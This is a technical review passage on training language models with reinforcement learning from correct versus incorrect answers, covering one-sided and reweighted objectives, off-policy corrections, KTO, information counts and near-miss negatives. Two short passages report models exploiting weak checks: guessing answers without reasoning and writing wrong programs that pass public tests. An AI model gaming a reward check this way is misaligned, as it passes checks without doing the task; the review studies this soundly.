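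Success-only training uses rewards of 1 and 0, and failure-only training uses 0 and −1, so their rewards differ only by a constant. Subtracting a constant from every reward leaves the average update unchanged as long as the answers come from the current policy, as *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) also derives. The two methods would therefore produce the same policy if the steps were tiny and each one used a very large number of new answers.

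Successes and failures contribute symmetrically to the average gradient in RLVR. Any difference in the results must come from small samples, reusing answers after the policy has changed, or implementation details such as how the code averages over answers of different lengths.

Small samples alone could explain much of the loss of variety. Suppose the policy always solves a problem, using method A half the time and method B the other half. Eight attempts might include five with A and three with B. Success-only training then raises A's logit by an average of 0.125 per answer and lowers B's by the same amount, which makes A more likely to be sampled. Nothing pulls the policy back toward an even split, so over many rounds it can drift toward a single method by chance. Failure-only training does nothing on this problem because there are no failures to penalize.

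### A model trained only on its mistakes

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition problems, with eight attempts per problem. They tested the models on separate MATH problems and on two small competition sets, AIME 2025 and AMC23. The table shows Pass@1 and Pass@256 for the 7-billion-parameter model. GRPO and PPO are standard algorithms that use both correct and incorrect answers, and the last row shows results for an objective that weights the two unequally.

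| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 | AMC23, k = 1 | AMC23, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
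| Reweighted | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

On a single attempt, failure-only training scored within a point of GRPO on all three tests, although it never directly made a correct answer more likely. Success-only training had the best single-attempt scores on the two small tests but fell below the starting model at 256 attempts on all three. The eight-attempt crossover is approximate, because success-only training fell behind the starting model at four attempts on MATH and at eight on AMC23, while the two were about level from 16 to 128 attempts on AIME 2025. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and failure-only training led the starting model by just two of them at 256 attempts. The drop from 96.9 to 91.2 on MATH is much stronger evidence that success-only training reduces variety.

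Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It dropped quickly in success-only training and stayed close to its original level in failure-only training, with PPO and GRPO in between.

At 256 attempts, failure-only training just matched the starting model on MATH and AMC23. It mostly raised the model's first-attempt success on problems the model could already solve given many attempts. The results for Qwen3-4B are consistent with this. Zhu and colleagues trained and tested that model with its extended reasoning mode switched off. Failure-only training raised its Pass@1 on MATH to 94.0, compared with 93.9 for GRPO. The original model scored 94.5 with reasoning mode switched on, so penalties were enough to bring out an ability it already had. Success-only training brought no improvement and lowered Pass@k on MATH and AMC23.

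The two one-sided runs also used different amounts of data. Each discarded the other kind of answer, so as a model improved, success-only training had more answers to learn from and failure-only training had fewer. Some of the difference in entropy may reflect how much each run changed the model on problems it could already solve.

The reweighted objective, Weighted-REINFORCE, trains on both correct and incorrect answers but reduces the reward for a correct one from +1 to +0.1, while an incorrect one still receives −1. On MATH it had the best or joint-best score at every number of attempts up to 64, and on AIME 2025 at every number except one. Failure-only training made performance decline noticeably when continued for hundreds of steps, and Weighted-REINFORCE avoided this. Zhu and colleagues conclude that long training may need some reinforcement of correct answers, and suggest using failure-only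 training as a warm-up.

### Models that one-sided training damages

Tang and colleagues objected that the earlier experiments used simple training problems and few models. They repeated the one-sided training with three models on DAPO-Math, a different set of mathematics problems, for 300 steps with eight attempts per problem. They compared the results with training on both kinds of answers using DAPO, a refinement of GRPO.

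| Starting model | Successes only | Failures only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | reward rose, but less than with both | reward rose, but less than with both |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | reward fell sharply, then recovered as the model guessed answers without reasoning | reward fluctuated without steady progress, and some output became garbled |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | reasoning got worse | reasoning got worse |

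Zhu and colleagues had used the first model. Training it only on failures kept its Pass@32 at about the level that DAPO reached, and training it on either successes or failures alone improved results on more validation problems than it worsened. The earlier result therefore partly holds for that model. It doesn't hold for the other two, where Tang and colleagues found that training worked only with both successes and failures.

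On Qwen3-8B-Base, training on only the successes shortened the responses until the model gave answers with no working. A check of the final answer doesn't prevent this, because it rewards a lucky guess as much as a careful solution. Training on only the failures can lower the probability of each plausible continuation in turn without ever showing the model a good one. Tang and colleagues attribute the garbled text from failure-only training to probability moving from likely tokens to irrelevant ones. *Mirage or Method?* also found negative samples less reliable where a model was weak.

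The two studies differ in other ways that might matter. A run of 300 steps may be long enough to reach the decline that Zhu and colleagues saw. Tang and colleagues also split each batch of 512 into 16 updates of 32, whereas Zhu and colleagues split each batch of 1,024 into four updates of 256. By the last update on a batch, Tang and colleagues' policy had therefore changed more times since generating the answers, which weakens the argument that the two halves agree on average. Neither study varied the number of updates per batch separately from the model.

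Even so, they agree about diversity. In Tang and colleagues' runs, success-only training lowered entropy and shortened responses, while failure-only training kept entropy higher and lengthened them. Tang and colleagues also counted how many short word sequences in each new answer had appeared in earlier correct answers and how many were new. Success-only training reused the most sequences, and failure-only training produced the most new ones. Garbled text would also count as new, so new sequences aren't necessarily good. But on problems outside the training set, models trained only on failures did better than those trained only on successes, despite doing worse on the training problems.

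In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained models to pick the correct program from two to five candidates without running them. They compared GRPO with RAFT, a success-only method that samples answers from the current model and applies SFT to the correct ones. RAFT was about 12.6 percentage points worse with models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The smallest RAFT model scored 32.3 percent, compared with 32.1 percent for guessing. At the larger sizes, RAFT's reward stopped rising or fell during training. When the models ranked all the candidates instead of picking one, GRPO's advantage grew with model size, though it nearly disappeared when the wrong programs were almost correct. Both methods received the same number of updates, but a RAFT update at the largest size took only about a third as much computation. The comparison didn't include failure-only training.

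In *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026), success-only training did poorly because the positive labels were unreliable. The model had to find the screen element that an instruction referred to, and it created its own labels. Training only on the supposed successes made the reward converge faster, but accuracy barely improved and later fell as the model became more confident in its own mistakes. The asymmetry is in the feedback, as it is with the one-sided checkers for which Xu and colleagues designed their failure-only method.

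Training on successes alone may still be enough. *Improving Reasoning Ability via Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation under Positive Rollouts* (2026) presents a method based on correct answers and cites a precedent in image recognition, where BYOL and SimSiam learned useful representations without the negative examples that earlier systems had needed. The paper attributes the limits of SFT to the SFT loss, which encourages little exploration. RAFT uses the same loss, so its poor results might be partly due to the loss rather than the absence of failures.

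### Changing the balance instead

Keeping both kinds of answers but weighting them differently has worked on a wider range of models. When a policy samples new answers to a single problem, its average update has the same direction for any positive weights on the successes and failures. Unequal weights change the size of the update and how sampling noise affects the policy.

Using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Tang and colleagues multiplied the advantages of either successes or failures by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5, leaving the other unchanged. More weight on successes made the training reward rise faster but reduced entropy and response length, and more weight on failures did the reverse. Weighting successes half as much as failures gave the best validation results. Doubling the weight on successes had about the same effect as halving the weight on failures, probably because the AdamW optimizer largely cancels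 out changes in overall scale.

They also tested Weighted-REINFORCE on all three models. The figures are average accuracies over three mathematics tests, a science test and a programming test.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-8B-Base | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.0 | 42.5 | 58.9 |
| DAPO | 36.3 | 44.1 | 60.1 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 37.4 | 45.3 | 60.9 |
| A3PO | 40.4 | 48.7 | 63.4 |

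Extra weight on failures therefore helped a little, even for the models that failure-only training had damaged. The lead over DAPO is about a point, similar to the reported margins of error. Tang and colleagues also used these same tests to pick the best checkpoint from each run.

The paper's own method, A3PO, also takes into account how likely each token was. Rewarding the third token in the earlier example, which has a probability of 0.1, pushes the three logits by −0.06, −0.03 and +0.09 and so spreads the probability more evenly. Penalizing it concentrates the probability. Rewarding a token that was already likely narrows the distribution, and this is the usual case because a policy mostly writes likely tokens. A3PO gives extra weight to the least likely fifth of tokens in correct answers and the most likely fifth in incorrect ones. These tokens start with double weight, and the extra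 shrinks to nothing over 200 steps because keeping it longer made training unstable. On Qwen3-8B-Base, A3PO averaged 53.2 on the three mathematics tests. Removing the extra weight from either the correct or the incorrect answers lowered the average to 50.8.

Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, studied the balance on a larger scale at Meta. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 32-billion-parameter coding model on 25,000 competitive programming problems. They started with a simple version of GRPO, which gives successes and failures equal total weight on every problem by giving more weight to each answer of the rarer kind. They then kept the weight of successes fixed and scaled the weight of failures up or down.

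Favoring successes made entropy collapse, which Decugis and colleagues attribute to correct solutions being few and similar. Favoring failures raised performance quickly and kept entropy high, but the reward later declined, Pass@100 fell and GRPO caught up. This matches the decline that Zhu and colleagues reported. In Decugis and colleagues' explanation, the failed programs had little in common, so most of the pushes away from them canceled out, leaving mainly a shared push against tokens that don't belong in code. In the 7-billion-parameter model, up to 90 percent of the total weight change was in the output layer, where it ran almost entirely along a single direction. This allowed fast early progress but left the model little room to learn anything more specific.

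They also found that entropy didn't correlate with Pass@100 across their methods. High entropy therefore can't fully explain why failure-only training preserved Pass@k in mathematics, because a model can spread its probability over many useless answers. Their own method adjusts the weights during training according to recent entropy and success rates. They report that it reached its best single-attempt accuracy 20,000 steps sooner than the best fixed weighting at the smaller size and 2,000 steps sooner at the larger one.

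### Failures written by another policy

Developers often train off-policy, on answers from an older version of the policy or from another model. The two halves of the objective then differ even on average. According to Venkatkrishna and colleagues, Arnal and colleagues (2025) found that successes matter more than failures, and Zhu and colleagues found the reverse. Arnal and colleagues trained on stored answers, while Zhu and colleagues kept sampling new ones, which may explain much of the disagreement.

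Training on stored failures can keep lowering their probability without limit, as it can with rejected responses in DPO. Le Roux and colleagues point out that a policy sampling its own answers rarely produces one that has become very unlikely, so that answer is seldom penalized again. A stored answer stays in the data and keeps being penalized, which can eventually ruin the model.

Discarding the failures makes training stable, but Le Roux and colleagues consider it wasteful because a hard problem may produce few correct answers. It also keeps the policy close to the one that wrote them. Their method, Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR), gives the two sides different weights:

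- correct answer: 1
- incorrect answer: π / μ, but never more than 1

Here π is the answer's current probability and μ is its probability under the policy that wrote it. If an incorrect answer had a probability of 0.1 when it was written and now has 0.01, its penalty counts a tenth as much. A correct answer with the same probabilities keeps its full weight. Applying the ratio to correct answers too would slow learning most for those that had become unlikely.

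Le Roux and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with Llama 3 8B. As the policy moved away from the one that generated the data, accuracy fell substantially without the correction, and PPO stopped improving. DPO did better, but not as well as TOPR. The rule is asymmetric, but its purpose is to make the failures usable. The researchers report that training on both successes and failures improved accuracy and data efficiency.

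Arnal and colleagues' method, AsymRE, favors successes by lowering the baseline, the number subtracted from every reward. If half the answers are correct and the rewards are 1 and 0, the usual baseline of 0.5 gives advantages of +0.5 and −0.5. Lowering it to 0.3 adds 0.2 to the advantage of every answer, right or wrong, giving +0.7 and −0.3. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) therefore interprets the change as regularization that makes the policy imitate its older version. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) adds that failures from a different policy aren't especially worth learning from, since they may be mistakes that the current policy wouldn't make. Decugis and colleagues write the shift with the opposite sign and class the method as favoring failures.

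Lowering the baseline has much the same effect as multiplying the penalties by a constant below one. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) notes that the two are closely related when rewards are binary, but treats them as separate methods because they start from different signals. A constant factor weakens every penalty equally, including those on mistakes the policy still makes often, whereas TOPR weakens only the penalties on answers that have become less likely.

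### Separate weights for good and bad responses

The same choice arises outside reinforcement learning when developers have single responses that users marked as good or bad. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed a loss function for such data called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. It is named after two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people value uncertain outcomes relative to a reference point. According to the theory, people are loss-averse, meaning that a loss affects them more than an equal gain. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiments with monetary gambles, the median person weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. Loss aversion concerns how people value outcomes and doesn't by itself imply that they learn more from losses.

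KTO compares each response's change in log-probability since the start of training with a reference point, z, which estimates how far the policy has moved overall. The push on the response's log-probability, upward for a good response and downward for a bad one, is

push = λ × β × s × (1 − s), where s = σ(β × (log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − z))

Developers can set λ separately for good and bad responses. With λ at 1 and β at 0.1, the push is 0.025 when a response is at the reference point and about 0.0045 when it is 30 units above or below it. The downward push therefore fades as a bad response becomes less likely, which ordinary DPO doesn't ensure. The upward push also fades for a good response that is very unlikely under the policy. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this fading as protection against wrong labels, but acknowledge that the model may fail to learn from difficult examples it needs.

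KTO weights good and bad responses at 1 by default, so it isn't loss-averse despite its name. When the numbers of good and bad responses differ, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weights that give the good ones between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones, which slightly favors gains. They suggest that producing good answers matters more than avoiding bad ones on most benchmarks, but that avoiding bad ones may matter more for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

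An experiment on UltraFeedback varied the weight on good responses while keeping the weight on bad ones at 1. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Weight on good responses | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| 1 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| 2 | 43.0 | 45.3 |

Equal weights did best of these three settings on both tests. Favoring bad responses two to one, close to the ratio in people's loss aversion, was especially harmful on BIG-Bench Hard. Favoring good responses by the same ratio did more harm on GSM8K. The data had equal numbers of good and bad responses, so neither needed extra weight to make up for a shortage.

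Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Llama-7B with KTO after discarding 90 percent of the good responses, which left one for every ten bad responses. To compensate, they gave each remaining good response a weight of 13.33, so the good responses together counted a third more than the bad ones. KTO still did better than DPO did with the full set of pairs. In another test, they kept only one response per prompt, which reduced the training data for Mistral-7B by 72 percent, and KTO again did better than DPO.

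These results show that a model can learn from good and bad responses without seeing them in pairs, and that it can learn from few good ones if each is given more weight. They don't show that bad responses are more informative than good ones. KTO also did better than DPO on the complete data, so part of its advantage comes from the loss. A fair comparison of good and bad responses would also need a run that discards 90 percent of the bad ones and keeps all the good ones.

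## How much a positive or a negative verdict can tell

A model may learn more from its successes than from its failures simply because the successes carry more information. Information theory provides a way to measure how much information a verdict of "right" or "wrong" carries for any learner. The amount depends mainly on how often the learner succeeds, so neither verdict is more informative in general.

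### Counting the bits

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. More generally, a message with probability p conveys −log₂ p bits, so unlikely messages convey more than likely ones.

Suppose a learner guesses at random on a question with ten options, one of them right. A verdict of "right" has a probability of 0.1 and conveys 3.32 bits, because it narrows ten possibilities to one. A verdict of "wrong" has a probability of 0.9 and conveys only 0.15 bits, because it leaves nine possibilities. With two options, each verdict conveys 1 bit, because either one identifies the right answer.

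On the ten-option question, a success is about 22 times as informative as a failure, but failures are nine times as common. Weighted by frequency, successes provide 0.33 bits per attempt and failures provide 0.14.

| Pass rate | Bits in "right" | Bits in "wrong" | Per attempt, from successes | Per attempt, from failures | Total per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
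| 0.1 | 3.32 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.47 |

A learner that usually succeeds gets most of its information from its failures. This asymmetry in the feedback depends on which verdict is rarer, not on which is positive.

Still, a surprising failure does less to identify the right option than a surprising success. Suppose a learner is 90 percent sure of one option and considers the other nine equally likely. "Wrong" then conveys 3.32 bits, as much as "right" did after the random guess. But "right" settled the answer, while "wrong" leaves nine options, and the learner needs another 3.17 bits to find the right one.

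A learner that rarely succeeds gets much more information from seeing the right answer than from a verdict on its own answer. The essay *bits per sample*, from Dwarkesh Patel's website, gives the example of a model that assigns "blue" a probability of 1 in 100,000 as the completion of "The sky is". Showing the model "blue" conveys 16.6 bits. Grading its own guess conveys about 0.0002 bits on average, because the guess is almost certain to be wrong. The essay adds that the bits from reinforcement learning may be more valuable, since they concern the tasks developers care about. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) cautions that reinforcement learning works far better in practice than such counts suggest. The count sets an upper limit on what a verdict can convey, but it doesn't predict how much a model will improve.

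Some evidence suggests that balanced verdicts help in training. In *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a policy eight attempts per problem and tried to bring lopsided results closer to four successes and four failures. The policy started new attempts from the opening of a successful attempt on problems it mostly failed, and from the opening of a failed one on problems it mostly solved. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way on mathematics reached the ordinary method's training score in 110 steps instead of 211. It took 186 steps when only the mostly failed problems were rebalanced. Much of the speed-up therefore seems to have come from making failures more common on easy problems, although these were single training runs.

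### How GRPO weights the rarer verdict

GRPO already gives more weight to the rarer verdict. Besides subtracting the average reward, it divides the result by the standard deviation. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a pass rate of p, the resulting advantages are

- right answer: +√((1 − p) / p)
- wrong answer: −√(p / (1 − p))

At a pass rate of 0.1, the average reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so a right answer gets +3 and a wrong one gets −0.33. At a pass rate of 0.9, a right answer gets +0.33 and a wrong one gets −3.

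*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) proves that successes and failures always have equal total weight in GRPO. In ten attempts at a pass rate of 0.1, the one success has a weight of 3, and the nine failures together also have a weight of 3. GRPO thus gives more weight to the rarer verdict, but not as much as weighting by information would. In this example, it weights the success nine times as heavily as each failure, although the success carries 22 times as much information.

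These weights also affect how much each problem counts in training. According to *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026), the weights in a group of G answers, ignoring their signs, add up to 2G√(p(1 − p)), where p is the pass rate. For ten answers, that is 10 at a pass rate of 0.5 and 6 at 0.1 or 0.9. If GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation, the totals would be 5 and 1.8. The division therefore raises the weight of a lopsided problem from 36 to 60 percent of a balanced one's, while its verdicts carry 47 percent as much information. If every answer gets the same verdict, the problem contributes nothing.

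### When "wrong" is more reliable than "right"

The calculation so far assumes the verdicts are accurate. With the quick checks that Xu and colleagues study, a verdict of "wrong" is much more reliable than a verdict of "right". They measured how often rejected answers were wrong and how often accepted answers were wrong. The figures below are percentages for Qwen3-4B before training.

| Problems | Check | Rejected answers that are wrong | Accepted answers that are wrong | Wrong answers caught |
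|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACO (programming) | a few public tests | 100 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | a few public tests | 100 | 24.0 | 89.2 |
| CodeContests (programming) | a few public tests | 100 | 20.7 | 91.3 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | format and basic constraints | 100 | 73.0 | 34.8 |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | the model checks its own work | 95.8 | 46.3 | 12.5 |

The figure is 100 percent by construction, because every correct program must pass the public tests and every correct solution must satisfy the constraints.

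A reliable verdict isn't necessarily an informative one. The TACO figures imply that about 62 of every 1,000 answers are correct. The tests reject about 824 answers, all of them wrong, and accept about 176, including the 62 correct ones. A rejection lowers an answer's chance of being correct from 6 percent to zero, while an acceptance raises it from 6 to about 35 percent. Relative entropy measures how far a verdict shifts these probabilities, and it matches the earlier count when verdicts are accurate. By this measure, an acceptance conveys about 0.54 bits and a rejection 0.09. An acceptance is therefore more informative here, even though nearly two in three accepted answers are wrong.

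The stronger reason to distrust the acceptances is that a policy trained on them may write more incorrect programs that pass the tests, because rewarding every accepted program rewards those too. After GRPO training on CodeContests, a larger share of the accepted programs were wrong. After training with Xu and colleagues' method, Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO), the share fell from 20.7 to 16.6 percent.

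NOPO lowers the probability of rejected answers, with a penalty that fades as an answer becomes less likely than under the reference model. It also multiplies the penalty by the share of attempts at the problem that passed the check. If 4 of 16 attempts passed, each penalty counts a quarter as much, and if none passed, NOPO skips the problem. The accepted answers still matter as a sign that the policy has better answers to shift probability toward. When Xu and colleagues removed the scaling by pass rate, Pass@16 on three unseen programming sets fell from 41.4 to 38.5.

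The table shows the share of problems solved within 1, 16 and 512 attempts. All methods used the same incomplete checks in training, but Xu and colleagues scored them with full test suites. Weighted-REINFORCE is the earlier method that gives successes a tenth of the weight of failures.

| Training | CodeContests, k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 512 | LiveCodeBench, k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
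| None | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 | 26.0 | 34.4 | 42.3 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 | 29.4 | 36.2 | 41.7 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 22.4 | 47.6 | 63.6 | 26.2 | 38.5 | 48.6 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 | 25.3 | 39.6 | 50.9 |

On a single attempt, GRPO did best on both sets and beat NOPO by more than 10 points on CodeContests. The positive verdicts it learned from were unreliable, but they evidently still helped the model produce a correct program the first time. NOPO does better when the model gets several attempts, and its lead grows with the number of attempts. This resembles the result with accurate verdicts, where training only on failures preserved variety.

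These runs used the same problems for training and testing, though the models never saw the full tests during training. NOPO also did better on new problems. After training on CodeContests, its average Pass@16 on three other programming sets was 29.5, compared with 23.3 for GRPO and 23.7 for the untrained model. A reliable negative verdict is of little use, however, if the check rarely gives one. On OlympiadBench, where the check caught only about a tenth of the wrong answers, NOPO gained 0.9 points over GRPO with the smaller model and lost 0.5 with the larger one.

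### The label and the text

A preference pair has a single label that applies to both responses. If the model gave each response a 0.5 probability of winning, the label conveys 1 bit. If the model gave the recorded outcome a probability of 0.9, the label conveys 0.15 bits. "A beat B" and "B lost to A" are the same statement, so the label can't contain more information about the chosen response than about the rejected one.

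The texts differ in how much they convey. On the ten-option question, showing the learner the right answer conveys 3.32 bits, while showing it one wrong answer conveys 0.15. Open-ended writing can fail in far more than nine ways, so one failed example rules out an even smaller share of the possibilities.

How much a text adds also depends on where it came from. If the policy wrote the response, it could already produce that text, and only the verdict is new. A response from a stronger model may contain things the policy would rarely write. If that response has 300 tokens and the policy gives each a probability of one half, the text carries 300 bits, compared with about one for the label. A rejected response can carry just as many bits, but it shows the policy what to avoid. That difference fits Pan and colleagues' results, though a bit count doesn't capture it. Most of the bits in either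 text probably concern its wording.

Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, separate the verdict from the text exactly. The uncertainty about what a policy will write is the sum of

- the uncertainty about the verdict,
- the variety among successful answers, multiplied by the pass rate,
- the variety among failed answers, multiplied by the failure rate.

A random guess among ten options, one of them right, has 3.32 bits of uncertainty. A verdict of right or wrong resolves only 0.47 of them. The remaining 2.85 bits (0.9 × 3.17) are uncertainty about which of the nine possible mistakes the learner will make.

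Yu and colleagues trained Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six RLVR methods. Average uncertainty about the next token was higher in failed answers than in successful ones at all 12 endpoints they display. When they compared answers to the same questions, the difference was statistically clear at 10 of the 12. This fits the idea that failures are more varied than successes, but next-token uncertainty doesn't measure how many distinct mistakes there are. A model may simply be less certain when it is going wrong.

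### Training on right and wrong answers by the same rule

In most of the methods described so far, training raises the probability of good responses and lowers that of bad ones, so a difference in results could come from whether the probability was raised or lowered. Hamdan and Yuret avoided this in their two-copy experiment. They trained both copies, or heads, with ordinary SFT, which made each head's own answers more likely, whether those were right or wrong. They used the second head as a negative only at test time, by subtracting its log-likelihood for each option from the first head's.

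One of their questions asks which substance is a compound. The options include "table salt", which is right, and "salt water", which is wrong. Suppose the positive head gives them log-likelihoods of −1.0 and −0.9 per character, so on its own it would pick salt water. If the negative head gives them −1.3 and −0.7, subtracting its scores from the positive head's leaves +0.3 and −0.2, and the combined system picks table salt.

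The table shows accuracy on ARC-Challenge, the school science test, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text.

| Base model | ARC: untrained | Right answers only | Both heads | HellaSwag: untrained | Right answers only | Both heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 60.0 | 66.3 | 81.2 | 83.2 | 84.7 | 96.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.1 | 80.6 | 84.6 | 83.6 | 95.7 |
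| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 52.2 | 54.9 | 73.2 | 73.1 | 72.5 | 90.7 |

Right answers weren't necessary for the improvement. When Hamdan and Yuret replaced the positive head with the untrained model, the system learned from wrong answers alone. Its learning curve was similar, and it still did much better than a system trained only on right answers.

They also claim that, during a critical phase, a wrong answer can improve accuracy ten times as much as a right one. That ratio compares the steepest part of one curve with the average slope of the other. The positive head alone also starts at 60 percent, while the combined system can only guess before training, because its two heads are identical and every option gets a difference of zero. Part of the sudden jump may be the two heads becoming different enough for the subtraction to work.

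The different starting points don't explain the final gap of about 15 points, but the subtraction might explain some of it. Subtracting cancels whatever makes an option likely regardless of the question, such as common wording. A fairer comparison would subtract the untrained model's log-likelihoods from the positive head's. That would use the same scoring method with right answers only. Hamdan and Yuret don't report this comparison.

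The control with unrelated wrong answers strengthens the concern, because it still reached 70 percent on ARC. Answering the compound question with "is playing the piano" contains no information about science. Roughly 4 of the 15 points gained over the positive head therefore seem to need no relevant content. The rest depended on wrong answers that suited the question, but even those may have helped partly because the head learned what wrong options look like. This is a particular concern for HellaSwag, whose wrong endings are machine-generated.

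The system only scores given options, so ruling out the attractive wrong ones leaves the right one. A model writing its own answer has no fixed set of options to eliminate from, so the result may not carry over to methods in which a policy generates text.

Even with these caveats, Hamdan and Yuret's measurements suggest why wrong answers helped. The head trained on right answers made the correct options more likely but barely reduced the likelihood of plausible wrong ones. The head trained on wrong answers made the plausible wrong options much more likely and the correct ones less likely, even though its training included no correct answers. Subtracting the second head from the first therefore corrected the first head's main weakness.

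### Wrong answers that look right

Hamdan and Yuret also found that wrong answers were more useful when they were more plausible. The negative head learned most from "salt water", less from "reduce the energy requirements", which was the answer to a different science question, and least from the piano answer. They trace the idea to Patrick Winston, who argued in 1970 that near misses are especially useful for learning concepts.

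One reason is that "wrong" conveys less information when the model already gave the answer a low chance of being right. If that chance was 60 percent, "wrong" conveys 1.32 bits. If it was one in a thousand, as it might be for an absurd answer, "wrong" conveys about 0.001 bits.

Di, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal*, trained a model to produce convincing mistakes. It earned the most reward when its final answer was wrong but its reasoning scored well with a reward model and a language model judge. It lost reward for bad formatting, an easy way to get an answer wrong. In one example, the reward model scored a convincing wrong solution at +3.34, a correct solution at +3.21 and an ordinary wrong solution at −3.13. The ordinary mistakes were mostly faulty reasoning steps, while the convincing ones more often relied on a false fact or theorem.

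Di and colleagues then used DPO on models already trained with reinforcement learning. The chosen responses were each model's own correct solutions, and only the source of the rejected responses varied. The figures below are averages of the seven test scores. The published averages are lower because they divide the same sums by eight.

| Model | Reinforcement learning only | Then DPO with ordinary wrong answers | Then DPO with convincing wrong answers |
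|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 45.1 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 36.7 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 28.0 | 27.4 | 28.3 |

Using convincing wrong answers worked better than using ordinary ones for all three models, but it improved on reinforcement learning alone by only 0.3 to 0.6 points. These gains are hard to reconcile with the 2.03 percent average improvement claimed in the abstract. They were also uneven, as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on the 2024 AIME competition problems but got worse on three of the seven tests.

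The comparison varies more than plausibility, because a separately trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote all the convincing answers. The 3-billion-parameter model, whose results differ most, was therefore trained on convincing answers from a larger model.

A convincing rejected answer helps training only if it is wrong. In a separate test, Di and colleagues applied DPO directly to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, without the earlier reinforcement learning. When the rejected responses were convincing wrong answers, the model's average score on five mathematics tests rose from 33.3 to 34.5. When they no longer required the rejected answers to be wrong, the average fell to 27.0.

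Near misses can also be harder to learn from, because preferred and rejected responses that are similar can cause weak updates in reward models and likelihood displacement in DPO. A rejected response can therefore contain a lot of information that a particular training loss uses poorly.

### Which rejected responses would be ideal

Some developers pair each chosen response with a rejected one that is almost as good, while others look for the widest possible gap in quality. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Differential Information* that the right choice depends on the policy the developer wants. They represent the information needed to turn the reference model into that target policy as a "differential information distribution". To compute it, they divide each response's probability under the target policy by its probability under the reference model, then rescale the ratios to sum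 to one.

If the chosen responses come from the reference model, the ideal distribution of rejected responses is

π_rejected(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × (π_ref(y) / π_target(y))^β

Pan and colleagues' formula for the best DPO policy gives the same result when solved for the rejected responses. The table shows the calculation for three possible responses.

| Response | Reference model, which also supplies the chosen responses | Target policy | Ideal rejected responses, β = 1 | Ideal rejected responses, β = 0.1 |
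|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

Even response A, which the target favors, should often be rejected. With β at its usual value of 0.1, the ideal rejected responses have almost the same distribution as the chosen ones. Small differences are enough because a perfectly trained policy raises the ratio between how often a response is chosen and how often it is rejected to the tenth power. The information is spread over many pairs, and any single pair is very weak evidence of which response is better.

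The formula is hard to use in practice because it requires the target policy's probabilities, which developers usually don't know. It also assumes that data is unlimited and that the chosen responses come from the reference model, but they often come from a stronger model.

Won and colleagues checked the theory on artificial data with a known target. DPO recovered the target and came closer to it than four other preference losses did. On real data, they compared DPO with a version that leaves out the reference model, and a reward model scored the results of ordinary DPO higher. These experiments support the form of DPO's loss but don't test the formula for rejected responses.

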